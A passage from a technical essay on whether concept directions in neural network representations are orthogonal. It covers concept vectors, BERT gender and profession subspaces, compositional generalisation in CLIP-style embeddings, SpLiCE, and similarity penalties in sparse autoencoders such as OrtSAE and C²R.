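The labels are also unreliable. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) asked two people to label 1,000 of the images independently. The two disagreed about "Young" for 169 images and about "Pale Skin" for 237. In samples of the original labels, the researchers judged 39% of those indicating a beard and 30% of those indicating a necktie to be wrong, though some of the neckties may have been visible only in the uncropped photographs. A small change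 in AUROC against such labels is weak evidence of how well a vector matches the concept.

We cannot answer the question from cosines either. Nicolson and colleagues define entanglement by how a vector responds to examples, so a "striped" vector is entangled with "red" if red images score higher on it than other images do. This can happen even when the two vectors are perpendicular, because the network may store the concepts along overlapping directions.

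Better evidence would come from adding the "Young" vector to faces and checking whether they look younger while their hair stays the same colour. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) show why such interventions matter. They studied two language models using sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and topic. Most features they extracted were informative about only one of these concepts, but steering with one feature often changed several. Steering with two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so features that did not interact could still each change several concepts.

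The network may also not use a concept at all. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested a skin-cancer classifier trained on images without timestamps. They audited it with images in which timestamps often appeared together with another artefact. The timestamp's correct importance was zero, but classifier CAVs gave it between 0.5% and 11% of the total, and a covariance-based version gave it about 9%. Their own method, which divides the variance of the activations among all the concepts at once, gave it less than 1%. Rane and colleagues, two of whom (including Pahde) also wrote the orthogonality paper, describe forced orthogonality as a fix for one symptom of analysing concepts one at a time.

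### Gender and profession in BERT

The answer can also depend on the method used to find a concept. Naowarat and colleagues compared several ways of estimating the subspaces for gender and profession in BERT's representations of biographies.

The table shows how accurately a classifier predicted gender from each subspace and from what remained after that subspace was erased. The classifier was 99.1% accurate on the complete representation, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. The covariance method uses the same formula as the Pattern-CAV. LEACE, a method designed for erasing concepts, also whitens the activations.

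| Method of finding the subspaces | Inside the gender subspace | After erasing the gender subspace | Inside the profession subspace | After erasing the profession subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3% | 98.7% | 86.5% | 99.2% |
| Covariance | 99.1% | 58.6% | 99.2% | 84.8% |
| LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% | 73.4% | 84.9% |

All three methods found a direction that identifies gender almost perfectly. But erasing the direction found by logistic regression had little effect, because BERT also stores the information elsewhere. BERT therefore has no unique "gender direction", and even if one such direction is orthogonal to another concept, the others may not be.

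The overlap between gender and profession varied even more. With the same model and biographies, gender was almost fully readable from the profession subspace found by the covariance method, but much less so from the one found by LEACE. Part of the overlap is real, because some jobs are held mostly by women and others mostly by men.

The relation was one-sided with all three methods, which a symmetric measure such as cosine similarity cannot show. This is partly because a single gender coordinate can do little to distinguish 28 professions, while a many-dimensional profession subspace can easily include gender.

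Naowarat and colleagues found a related trade-off in HuBERT, a speech model. They used recordings of 1,172 people to estimate a subspace for speaker identity, then tested it on 40 new speakers. With 40 dimensions, a classifier identified the new speakers 61% of the time from the subspace and 40% of the time after erasing it. With 500 dimensions, accuracy was 77% from the subspace and 7% after erasing it. But the larger subspace also contained much more information about what the speakers were saying. The accuracy of recognising individual speech sounds from the subspace rose from 11% to 70%.

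## Orthogonal attributes and composition in image-text embeddings

Models such as CLIP convert images and captions into vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The embedding of the text "a photo of a cat" can then serve as a classifier, because its dot product with an image's embedding tends to be larger when the image shows a cat. The same vector has to work for cats of every colour in every setting, including combinations missing from the training images.

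In image generators, disentangled coordinates seemed neither necessary nor sufficient for handling new combinations. However, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, orthogonality is necessary for linear classifiers to handle new combinations, and that orthogonality and additivity together are sufficient.

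### Three requirements

Uselis and colleagues describe each image by k concepts, such as colour and shape, each with a fixed set of possible values. The encoder stays fixed, and a linear classifier for each concept is trained on images that show only some combinations of values. They require three properties. *Divisibility* means that for every combination of values, some point in the embedding space makes the classifiers output that combination. *Transferability* means that classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations classify all the others correctly. *Stability* means that classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for any given image.

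Divisibility alone requires at least as many dimensions as concepts. Each two-valued concept splits the space along a flat boundary. Three such concepts have eight combinations, but three lines split a plane into at most seven regions. Superposition can fit more features than dimensions only because few of them are active at once, whereas divisibility requires every combination to be possible.

The theorem covers concepts with two values and classifiers trained by gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss. The permitted training sets can be all those with 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, which is just over half. Alternatively, each can consist of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. If the three requirements hold, every embedding is a sum of one vector per concept,

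z = u_1(c_1) + … + u_k(c_k),

where c_i is the value of concept i. In addition, the shifts u_i(1) − u_i(0) for different concepts are orthogonal to each other. Conversely, classifiers trained on embeddings of this form transfer to every combination and are stable.

The change in an embedding when a blue object becomes red must therefore be orthogonal to the change when a square becomes a circle. But the vectors for "red" and "blue" need not be orthogonal to each other, because they are values of the same concept.

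### Why the shifts are perpendicular

Take two concepts, colour and shape, and train on three of the four combinations. If a flat boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent approaches the one with the widest margin, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. That boundary is perpendicular to the shortest line segment between the two classes, where each class includes all weighted averages of its examples. The classifier's scores are scaled to be +1 and −1 at the two edges of the margin. The proof then has four steps:

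1. Suppose the training set contains a red square, a blue square and a red circle. The blue square is the only blue example, so it lies exactly on the edge of the margin. Each of the four combinations is the only example of its colour in some training set, and stability makes the colour classifier the same for all of them. Both red shapes therefore score exactly +1 on colour and both blue shapes exactly −1, so changing the shape does not affect the colour score. Likewise, changing the colour does not affect the shape score.
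2. In this training set, the shortest segment between the colours runs from the blue square to some point between the red square and the red circle. In the set where the red square is the only red example, it runs from some point between the blue square and the blue circle to the red square. Both segments belong to the same classifier, so they have the same length and direction. But the first can only move the shape score towards "circle", and the second can only move it towards "square". Neither can change it at all, so both segments join the blue square to the red square.
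3. The shift from the blue square to the red square therefore points along the colour classifier's weight vector, with a length that depends only on that classifier. The same argument for circles gives the same shift, so the embeddings are additive.
4. Changing the shape leaves the colour score unchanged, so the shape shift is perpendicular to the colour classifier's weight vector, and therefore to the colour shift.

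### How much depends on stability

The exact right angles depend on stability. To see this, suppose the embeddings are additive, with the blue square at the origin, the red square at d1, the blue circle at d2 and the red circle at d1 + d2. The shifts d1 and d2 have length one and a positive cosine ρ, so they are not orthogonal.

If the training set lacks the red circle, the colour classifier uses the direction d1 − ρ d2, the dual read direction from the email example, and its output doesn't depend on shape. If the training set lacks the blue circle instead, the classifier uses d1 with a boundary at 0.5, and the unseen blue circle scores ρ.

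With ρ = 0.3, this second classifier still classifies the blue circle correctly. The other two training sets give similar results, so classification is perfect whichever combination is missing. But the classifiers differ, so they are not stable. With ρ above 0.5, the second classifier labels the blue circle as red. In this example, the classifiers recognise every new combination only if the shifts are between 60 and 120 degrees apart. The shifts have to be exactly 90 degrees apart only if retraining on different combinations must leave every probability unchanged.

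Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and suggest studying approximate versions. They show that without it, perfect classification does not guarantee additive embeddings, because the embeddings can move within their regions without crossing a boundary. They note that if the embeddings are additive but not orthogonal, classifiers that work for every combination still exist, though ordinary training might not find them. The theorem also assumes that the classifiers are retrained on many different sets while the encoder stays fixed, but in practice developers train an encoder once, on one dataset.

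### Angles in pretrained encoders

Uselis and colleagues measured these angles in pretrained models from three families: CLIP, the similar SigLIP, and DINO, which learns from images without captions. They used a coloured version of dSprites, the robot-arm images from MPI3D, and computer-generated pictures of animals in various settings. To find the vector for a value such as "red", they averaged the embeddings of all images with that value and subtracted the average for the whole concept, in this case colour. They then calculated the absolute cosines between these vectors.

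The average was about 0.53 to 0.55 between values of the same concept and 0.09 to 0.12 between values of different concepts. In an untrained encoder, the average between values of different concepts was 0.32.

Subtracting the concept's average automatically produces some similarity within a concept. The vectors for a two-valued concept become exact opposites, and those for three equally distinct values have cosines of −0.5. The average similarities between different concepts are therefore more informative. They suggest that training moves concepts towards right angles, although 0.09 to 0.12 is still three or four times the average for random directions in 768 dimensions.

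The contrast was weaker on ImageNet-AO, a collection of images of unusual adjective–noun pairs. In one CLIP model, the average was 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives, and 0.07 between nouns and adjectives.

The embeddings were only partly additive. After Uselis and colleagues whitened them and kept only the directions that the classifiers used, sums of one vector per concept explained 40–60% of the variance, compared with 12–42% for an untrained encoder. They then trained classifiers on 10% of the concept combinations and tested them on unseen ones, and models with more additive embeddings did better. This fits the theory, but stronger models might do well on both measures for other reasons. The correlation is also with additivity, so it does not show that orthogonality matters.

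Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, had already distinguished between attributes and their values. In CLIP's embeddings of simple computer-drawn objects, "red" had a cosine of −0.49 with "green" but only −0.03 with "sphere". Some pairs from different attributes overlapped more; "blue" and "cylinder" had a cosine of 0.19. Stein and colleagues also proved that different attributes are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, but they assumed that the vectors for combinations such as "red sphere" and "red cube" are independent random draws, which ignores the similarity one would expect between two red objects.

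Their method for finding concepts without labels searches for a subspace in which the embeddings form clusters, and treats each cluster as one value of an attribute. It then removes that subspace and searches again. Different attributes are therefore orthogonal, but the values of one attribute can lie at any angle to each other. For the computer-drawn objects, the vectors it found had an average cosine of 0.99 with those based on the true labels, compared with at most 0.75 for the other methods. For photographs of birds, the figures were 0.77 and 0.72.

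### Which object is red?

A sum of attribute vectors cannot fully describe a scene with several objects. The sum "red" + "cube" + "blue" + "sphere" is the same for a red cube beside a blue sphere as for a blue cube beside a red sphere, whatever the angles between the vectors. CLIP often confuses captions that differ only in this way.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) shows that a linear classifier can extract which colour belongs to which object from either CLIP's image embeddings or its text embeddings. The problem is that the two encoders represent this information differently, and a linear transformation of the text embeddings improves the match. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) attributes the mismatch to the complicated way models combine concepts into objects. Making the attributes more orthogonal would not solve this problem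 by itself.

### ConceptBasis: two sources of overlap

Uselis and colleagues could use simple averages because most of their datasets contained every combination of values. In ordinary photographs, correlations between concepts would distort these averages. Zhou and Gerych's method, ConceptBasis, first corrects for this distortion and then reduces the remaining overlap.

Zhou and Gerych used THINGS, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, with 1,298 kinds of object for training and another 278 for testing. A language model judged whether each of 256 properties, such as "animal" or "wearable", applied to the object in each photograph. They kept the encoder, SigLIP 2, fixed and trained two small networks, called adapters, to convert its image and caption embeddings from 1,536 dimensions to 256 while still matching images with their captions.

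To estimate the concept directions, let each row of Z be the adapted embedding of one image and each row of Y its 256 labels, with the average row subtracted from both. Joint ridge regression gives

B = (YᵀY/n + αI)⁻¹ YᵀZ/n,

where n is the number of images. Row k of B estimates the partial effect of concept k, and scaling it to length one gives the direction d_k. The last factor, YᵀZ/n, contains the covariances between labels and embeddings. By itself, it would give the same directions as differences of group means. The inverse matrix corrects for correlations between the labels.

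The constant α keeps the estimates stable when labels are rare or strongly correlated, but it also weakens the correction. In the first email example, where the true directions were orthogonal, the group-mean estimates had a cosine of 0.88. Regression would reduce this to 0 with α = 0 and to 0.07 with α = 0.01, the value Zhou and Gerych used. A very large α would bring back the group-mean directions.

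After each pass through the data, the adapters take one training step to reduce the penalty

L = (1 / K(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠k} (d_j · d_k)²,

where K = 256. The full loss adds the same term for captions. Erogullari and colleagues also penalised squared cosines, but they changed only the concept vectors. Here the regression recalculates the directions from the embeddings, so the adapters can reduce the penalty only by changing the embeddings themselves.

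### What improves composition

If the directions combine well, summing an image's scores for several of its properties should help find it. Zhou and Gerych tested this with one image from each of the 278 unseen kinds of object. For each query, they took ten properties of one image and ranked all 278 images by their total score for those properties. The table shows how often the correct image was in the top five, which would happen 1.8% of the time by chance. Overlap is the root mean square of the cosines between directions.

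| How the adapters were trained | Directions used in the test | Overlap | Correct image in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images and captions only | Group means | .171 | .572 |
| Matching images and captions only | Partial effects | .111 | .575 |
| Matching images and captions only | Partial effects, then made exactly orthogonal | 0 | .657 |
| With a penalty on overlap between group means | Group means | .124 | .620 |
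| With a penalty on overlap between group means | Partial effects | .109 | .518 |
| With a penalty on overlap between partial effects (ConceptBasis) | Partial effects | .057 | .728 |
| Directly on retrieval from sums of properties | Partial effects | .104 | .822 |

The regression alone removed about a third of the overlap but hardly improved retrieval. This may be because partial effects estimate write directions, while the test uses them to read concepts. If the write directions still overlap, reading one concept picks up others. Group means overlap more, but they also benefit from correlated concepts that help identify the image.

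Making the partial effects exactly orthogonal after training, which changes only the reading directions, gave about half of ConceptBasis's improvement. Zhou and Gerych infer that orthogonal reading directions cannot fully cancel the overlap in the embeddings. They did not test dual reading directions, which might cancel more of the overlap but would also amplify noise.

Penalising overlap between group means was worse than no penalty when the test used partial effects. This may be because the penalty creates a false conflict between concepts to offset their correlation in the data. In the email example, if p1 and p2 are the partial effects of formality and politeness, the group-mean differences are p1 + 0.6 p2 and 0.6 p1 + p2. If p1 and p2 have length one, these differences are orthogonal only when the cosine of p1 and p2 is −0.88. A model trained to satisfy this condition would have to store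 formality and politeness almost as opposites, so making an email more formal would also make it less polite.

ConceptBasis avoids this by penalising overlap between the partial effects. Its final overlap of .057 is slightly below the .0625 expected for random directions in 256 dimensions.

Directions with less overlap did not always compose better, however. The exactly orthogonal directions did worse than ConceptBasis. Training directly on retrieval from sums of properties worked best, even though it left almost twice as much overlap as ConceptBasis. That method had an advantage because it was trained on the task used in the test, but its success shows that concepts can combine well without being especially close to orthogonal.

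### What ConceptBasis costs

Ordinary retrieval hardly changed. Given an image or a caption, the correct match was in the top five 96.7% of the time with ConceptBasis and 96.8% without the penalty. Both figures are close to 100%, so this test might miss small losses. It also compares two sets of adapters, so it doesn't show whether either lost information from the original 1,536-dimensional embeddings.

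Individual concepts became harder to detect, with an average AUROC of .868 compared with .907 for group means. Some of this loss may come from no longer using correlated concepts as clues. But the adapters trained directly on composition also used partial effects, and they scored .900. Controlling for correlated concepts therefore need not lower AUROC much, and the orthogonality penalty may account for much of the loss.

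The penalty also applies to every pair of the 256 concepts, including two colours or two materials, although the theorem gives no reason to make values of the same attribute orthogonal. The method could not make more than 256 concepts orthogonal without adding dimensions. Any systematic mistakes in the language model's labels become part of what each concept means.

*Efficiently Disentangling CLIP for Multi-Object Perception* (2025) applies a similar penalty to the names of object classes, to help a model recognise several objects in one picture. It trains a projection to make the similarity matrix of the class names as close as possible to the identity matrix. If this succeeded completely, "cat" would be no closer to "dog" than to "car".

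Researchers can also make embeddings easier to read without separating the concepts. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEDAR, which rotates the embeddings so that a few large values capture most of each one, then matches the new coordinates with words. Zhou and Gerych point out that rotation preserves every angle, so it cannot reduce the overlap between concept directions.

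### When overlapping words replace each other

Overlap can also make a concept disappear from a description of an image. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, describe a CLIP image embedding as a weighted sum of a few words. Their vocabulary has 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases. They removed near-duplicates only if their cosine exceeded 0.9, so many related words remain. The weights w minimise

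‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σ w_j, with every w_j ≥ 0,

where z is the image embedding and the columns of C are the word vectors, all scaled to length one. SpLiCE first centres the image and word embeddings, because CLIP places them in different regions of the space. The second term penalises the total weight, so most words get a weight of exactly zero.

Suppose an image's embedding equals the vector for "tiger", which has a cosine of 0.6 with "animal". With a penalty of λ = 0.25, "tiger" gets a weight of 0.75, leaving a quarter of its vector unexplained. "Animal" would get a positive weight only if its dot product with the unexplained part exceeded λ, because otherwise the weight would add more to the penalty than it took off the error. That dot product is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so "animal" gets a weight of zero, even though the image's projection on it is 0.6.

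Zhou and Gerych found that this happens often. Using a 10,000-word version of SpLiCE's vocabulary, they tested it on the 174 of their concepts that the vocabulary included. SpLiCE used an average of 13.5 words per image. Averaged across concepts, a concept's exact name had a weight of zero in 92.7% of the images that showed the concept. For 41 concepts, the weight was zero in every such image. One image of a tiger got the words "tiger", "snowy", "threatened" and "wildlife", but not "animal". An image of a strawberry got "strawberry", "nutritional" and "produce", but not "fruit". As a measure of whether a concept was present, the weights had an average AUROC of just .536.

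If the word vectors were orthogonal, each weight would depend only on the image's projection onto that word, so including "tiger" could not reduce the weight on "animal". But 10,000 word vectors cannot all be orthogonal in CLIP's 512 dimensions, and orthogonal vectors for "tiger" and "animal" would not reflect that every tiger is an animal.

The missing words matter less for SpLiCE's original purpose of giving short descriptions, because someone who reads "tiger" already knows that the picture shows an animal. But a weight of zero is not reliable evidence that a concept is absent, and setting a concept's weight to zero may not fully remove it. Bhalla and colleagues set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero for photographs of celebrities. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at identifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. The edit was quite selective,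 but the remaining related words may still have carried some information about glasses.

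## Penalising similarity between sparse autoencoder features

SpLiCE describes images with a fixed list of words. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its own list of directions from a network's activations, without labels. Researchers use these directions, called features, to examine and steer language models, but many of them are close together. Some researchers therefore push them apart during training.

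### Absorption and composition

An SAE learns to reconstruct the activations x of one layer of a language model, which itself stays fixed. It computes

z = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = z_1 d_1 + … + z_m d_m + c.

The encoder, on the left, gives each of the m features an activation z_i. The decoder, on the right, adds up the features' write directions d_i, here scaled to length one. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. The function σ sets most activations to zero. In the common BatchTopK version, it keeps only the largest activations in each batch, so that, say, 70 of 65,536 features are active per token on average. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖².

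Ideally, each feature would correspond to one concept, but the limit on active features can favour other arrangements. Suppose the model represents the word "elephant" as e + p, where e means "starts with E" and p, which is perpendicular to e and equally long, represents what is specific to elephants. An SAE with features along e and p needs both to reconstruct the word. An SAE with features along e and (e + p)/√2 needs only the second, so it can use another feature as well. Its "starts with E" feature then fires on "eagle" and "engine" but not on "elephant". In this failure, called absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs where the general one should fire.

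In composition, an SAE merges independent concepts into a single feature. For example, it may represent a red square with one "red square" feature instead of separate "red" and "square" features, again because one active feature uses less of the budget than two.

Both failures produce features whose directions are close together. In the example, the "elephant" feature has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "starts with E". If "red" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, "red square" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes penalising high cosine similarity to reduce both failures.

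### How far apart 65,536 directions can be

The main experiments used the language model Gemma 2 2B, whose layers have 2,304 dimensions. The SAE had 65,536 features, so their directions had to overlap. The Welch bound gives the smallest possible average overlap.

Take m vectors of length one in n dimensions, and let G be the table of all their dot products. The diagonal entries of G are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m. At most n of the eigenvalues are nonzero. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues, and this total is smallest when n eigenvalues each equal m/n. It is then m²/n. The diagonal supplies m of it, so the mean squared cosine over the m(m − 1) remaining entries is at least

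(m − n) / (n(m − 1)).

For 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, the root mean square cosine is therefore at least 0.0205. For random directions it is 1/√2304, or 0.0208, which is within 2% of this minimum. Training therefore cannot make the typical pair of features much more orthogonal than a random pair.

The closest pairs of features leave more room for improvement. Among this many random directions, the average cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbour is about 0.09, compared with 0.33 to 0.36 for features in BatchTopK SAEs trained on Gemma.

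### OrtSAE's penalty

OrtSAE adds a penalty to the BatchTopK training loss. At each step, it divides the features at random into K chunks. Within each chunk, it finds every feature's nearest neighbour and squares their cosine:

L = (1/K) Σ_k (1/|C_k|) Σ_{i in C_k} (max_{j in C_k, j ≠ i} cos(d_i, d_j))².

Comparing features only within chunks saves time by cutting the number of cosines per step from about 2.1 billion for all 65,536 features to about 270 million for eight chunks of 8,192. Since the chunk size stays fixed, the number of cosines grows in proportion to the number of features rather than to its square. Any two features land in the same chunk about once in eight steps, so a close pair is soon penalised. Smaller chunks miss more of these pairs, and the average nearest-neighbour cosine rose from about 0.10 with four chunks to about 0.20 with 64.

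Korznikov and colleagues also tried computing the penalty only every fifth step, with five times the weight, and got similar results. Training then took 361 minutes with eight chunks, compared with 325 for BatchTopK.

The penalty uses the largest *positive* cosine, so features can still point in opposite directions, as "formal" and "informal" might. It also excludes the many small overlaps that are unavoidable in a dictionary of this size. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), which focuses mainly on interventions, instead penalises overlap between all pairs of features.

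### Directions and firing

The penalty acts on the decoder's directions, but absorption is a fault in when features fire. The penalty affects firing indirectly, through the reconstruction error. If the "elephant" feature can only point along p, the SAE cannot reconstruct "elephant" well unless "starts with E" fires too. Correcting the firing this way requires an extra active feature for the same word.

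Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using layer 12 of Gemma. The directions changed as intended. With 70 active features, OrtSAE's nearest-neighbour cosine was 2.7 times lower than BatchTopK's and close to the value for random directions. Two other results are also about directions only:

- **Distinct features.** The abstract reports "9% more distinct features". What the experiment found is that 9% of OrtSAE's features had no counterpart in the BatchTopK SAE with a cosine of at least 0.2, while 1.5% of BatchTopK's features had no counterpart in OrtSAE.
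- **Composition.** A second SAE tried to rebuild each of the 65,536 decoder directions from about four of 16,384 simpler parts. It explained 15% less of their variance for OrtSAE than for BatchTopK, which suggests that fewer of OrtSAE's features are compounds.

Neither result shows that the new features are real. Almost all random directions would count as distinct, since their best match would have a cosine of only about 0.09. Some of the 9% may also be features that never fire. The reconstruction error barely affects such features, but the penalty still pushes them away from the others. A later replication found that 4.6% of OrtSAE's features never fired, compared with 0.06% of BatchTopK's. Even two ordinary SAEs can differ considerably. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that separate runs share only some of their features. The composition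 score has a similar weakness, because nearly perpendicular directions are hard to rebuild from shared parts whether or not they mean anything.

The evidence about when features fire is stronger. The absorption test measures how often a first-letter feature fails to fire on a word starting with that letter while a more specific feature fires instead. OrtSAE reduced the absorption rate by 0.17, or 65%. It also did 6% better on a test of removing spurious correlations. In that test, researchers switch off features associated with an irrelevant concept, such as gender, to stop a profession classifier from relying on it.

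OrtSAE did about as well as BatchTopK on the other main tests, including identifying a concept from a single feature and editing one attribute of a city without changing others. It explained slightly less of the activations' variance, but this hardly affected the language model's predictions. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the real activations, the model's loss rose from 2.4533 to 2.5319 with OrtSAE and 2.5312 with BatchTopK.

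The comparison with Matryoshka SAEs more clearly distinguishes the features' directions from when they fire. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of features, and the smallest group must reconstruct the activations by itself. That group may have no room for an "elephant" feature, so the "starts with E" feature has to fire on elephants too. The table shows results for layer 20 of Gemma with 70 active features.

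| SAE | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption rate | Spurious correlation removal | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.308 | 0.843 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.322 | 0.836 |
| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.385 | 0.811 |

Matryoshka's features are closer together than OrtSAE's, but Matryoshka has much less absorption and removes spurious correlations better. The two methods ranked the same way in Llama 3 8B. OrtSAE's advantage is better reconstruction.

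There is also a theoretical reason to measure when features fire separately from their directions. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features on the same inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn the same feature directions but identify different features in the same input.

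They also show why low overlap helps. Activations z are nearly unique if the decoder approximately preserves their length:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

where the columns of D are the directions. Requiring this for every possible combination of features would be hopeless to check, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for the features active in any two inputs from the data. For two features with cosine ρ, the squared length can change by a fraction of up to |ρ|, so δ has to be at least |ρ|. The theory therefore favours keeping active features well apart, but it does not require the cosines to be as low as those of random directions.

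### C²R: penalising activations as well

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached similar results in a different way. They argue that SAEs absorb features because the limit on activity applies to each input separately, so nothing makes the SAE represent a concept the same way across inputs.

Suppose a batch contains 100 words that start with E, four of which are "elephant". With separate features along e and p, "starts with E" fires 100 times and the elephant feature four times, all with a strength of 1, so the activations add up to 104. With absorption, "starts with E" fires 96 times with a strength of 1 and the elephant feature four times with a strength of 1.41, for a total of 101.7. A penalty on the sum of activations therefore pushes the autoencoder towards absorption.

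Jin and colleagues instead treat each feature's activations across the batch as a vector and add up the vectors' lengths. The total is √100 + √4 = 12 for the separate features and √96 + √8 = 12.6 with absorption, so the penalty now favours separate features over absorption.

Applied to all features, this would also merge unrelated concepts. The C²R penalty therefore compares each feature i only with its nearest neighbour j, and weights the pair by its squared cosine:

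L = (1/m) Σ_i ρ_ij² (‖z_i‖ + ‖z_j‖).

Here ‖z_i‖ is the length of feature i's activation vector, and ρ_ij is the cosine of the angle between the directions of features i and j, or zero if that cosine is negative. The SAE can reduce this penalty by concentrating the shared activity in one feature or by increasing the angle between the two directions. C²R also penalises similarity, but it acts most strongly on features that fire often and strongly, which gives rare features more time to develop. In C²R, 0.9% of features were dead, compared with 4.6% in OrtSAE.

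The next table gives averages over five training runs on layer 12 of Gemma, with 100 active features. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The last column measures how well the reconstructions preserve the language model's predictions, where 1 is perfect.

| SAE | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption rate | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.962 |
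| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.099 | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.960 |

This independently confirms that OrtSAE reduces absorption. C²R had less absorption than OrtSAE, but the difference here is within the uncertainty. C²R also had less absorption in single runs on Llama 3 8B (0.041 versus 0.098) and Qwen3 8B.

### Low cosine as a measure of quality

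Jin and colleagues use the nearest-neighbour cosine as their measure of composition, and C²R does best on it. But C²R's training loss penalises the same cosine, so this result mainly shows that training worked, not that the features are simpler or closer to the concepts the model uses.

But in one of the paper's own control experiments, which applied the penalty to all pairs of features instead of only nearest neighbours, the average nearest-neighbour cosine rose from 0.33 to 0.57 while absorption fell from 0.20 to 0.03. Reconstruction got worse, so this was not a better SAE overall. Still, it shows that features can become much more alike while absorption almost disappears.

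An untrained dictionary would also do very well on this measure. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. This version explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE. Yet in one comparison, its best single features identified concepts such as sentiment with 70% accuracy, the same as the fully trained SAE's. On the test of editing one attribute at a time, it scored 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the fully trained SAE. When the directions could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, the features were almost as easy to describe in words as the fully trained SAE's (0.88 versus 0.90).

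Among tens of thousands of directions, some will correlate with any given concept by chance, so OrtSAE's equal scores on these tests are weak evidence that its features match the model's own. The sanity checks did not cover absorption or the removal of spurious correlations, the two firing-related tests on which OrtSAE improved most clearly.

Cosine similarity can also mislead researchers who use it to look for a known concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) searched a GPT-2 Small SAE for features matching 83 concepts. A handful of features were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. Of the features that seemed to have recovered their concept, 14% had no causal effect in the tests.

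### "Dog" and "animal"

OrtSAE penalises similar features in the same way whether their similarity comes from absorption or from related concepts. The features for "dog" and "animal" should presumably overlap, so near-random angles between features suggest that the SAE has lost such relations.

But the activations can still preserve the relation. Let "dog" be the sum of "animal", with length 3, and a perpendicular refinement, with length 4, as in the earlier example of birds. An SAE could represent a dog with one feature along the sum, with an activation of 5 and a cosine of 0.6 with the "animal" feature. Or it could use the "animal" feature with an activation of 3 and a refinement feature with an activation of 4. The second version's two directions are perpendicular, but "animal" still fires on every dog. The reconstructed activations for dogs and wolves are also equally similar in both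 versions.

In this case, the penalty favours the more informative description. The decoder directions alone no longer show that the dog refinement belongs with "animal" rather than "furniture", but one can still find the relation by looking at which features fire together.

The penalty does more harm if no shared feature represents what similar concepts have in common. If "dog" and "wolf" are close and the SAE has no "animal" feature, pushing them apart gives each a direction that the model does not use. The months are also difficult, because twelve months arranged in a circle lie in one plane, which has room for at most four directions with no positive cosines between them. An SAE could use four seasonal features, but then it would have no separate feature for January. If it kept twelve nearly perpendicular month features, most of them would have to point out of the plane.

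Korznikov and colleagues give examples that favour the first possibility. They rebuilt a BatchTopK feature for the word "Queen" from two OrtSAE features, one for "Queen" and one for titles and royalty. A feature for "jaw" split into features for "jaw", the mouth and the letters "aw". In each case, the common part had gained its own feature. However, they chose only features that OrtSAE could rebuild with a cosine above 0.95, so the examples may not be typical.

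Korznikov and colleagues did not test directly whether related features remain related. One could check, across many WordNet categories, whether general features still fire on specific cases, such as "animal" on dogs and wolves, or compare human similarity ratings with which features fire together. The absorption test comes closest, since it measures whether a general feature fires on specific cases, but it uses spelling features such as "starts with E", and features for categories such as "animal" may behave differently. Korznikov and colleagues say that they also tested hierarchies of concepts, but they report a single absorption rate. They also count the smaller number of clusters among OrtSAE's directions as an improvement, although such clusters corresponded to real categories in the bag-of-words network.

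In layer 20 of Gemma, C²R's average nearest-neighbour cosine was 0.078, below the 0.09 expected by chance, so its feature directions are spread more evenly than random ones. If any related features had kept a noticeable overlap, the others would have to be even further apart. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

### Building the hierarchy into the autoencoder

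Other SAEs explicitly represent the relation between parent and child features. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues gave each general feature its own small SAE. When "dog" fires, its small SAE activates at most one refinement, such as "corgi, given dog", in a space of four or eight dimensions. The reconstruction adds the refinement to the "dog" direction, which all breeds share. "Corgi" cannot absorb "dog" because it cannot fire unless "dog" does.

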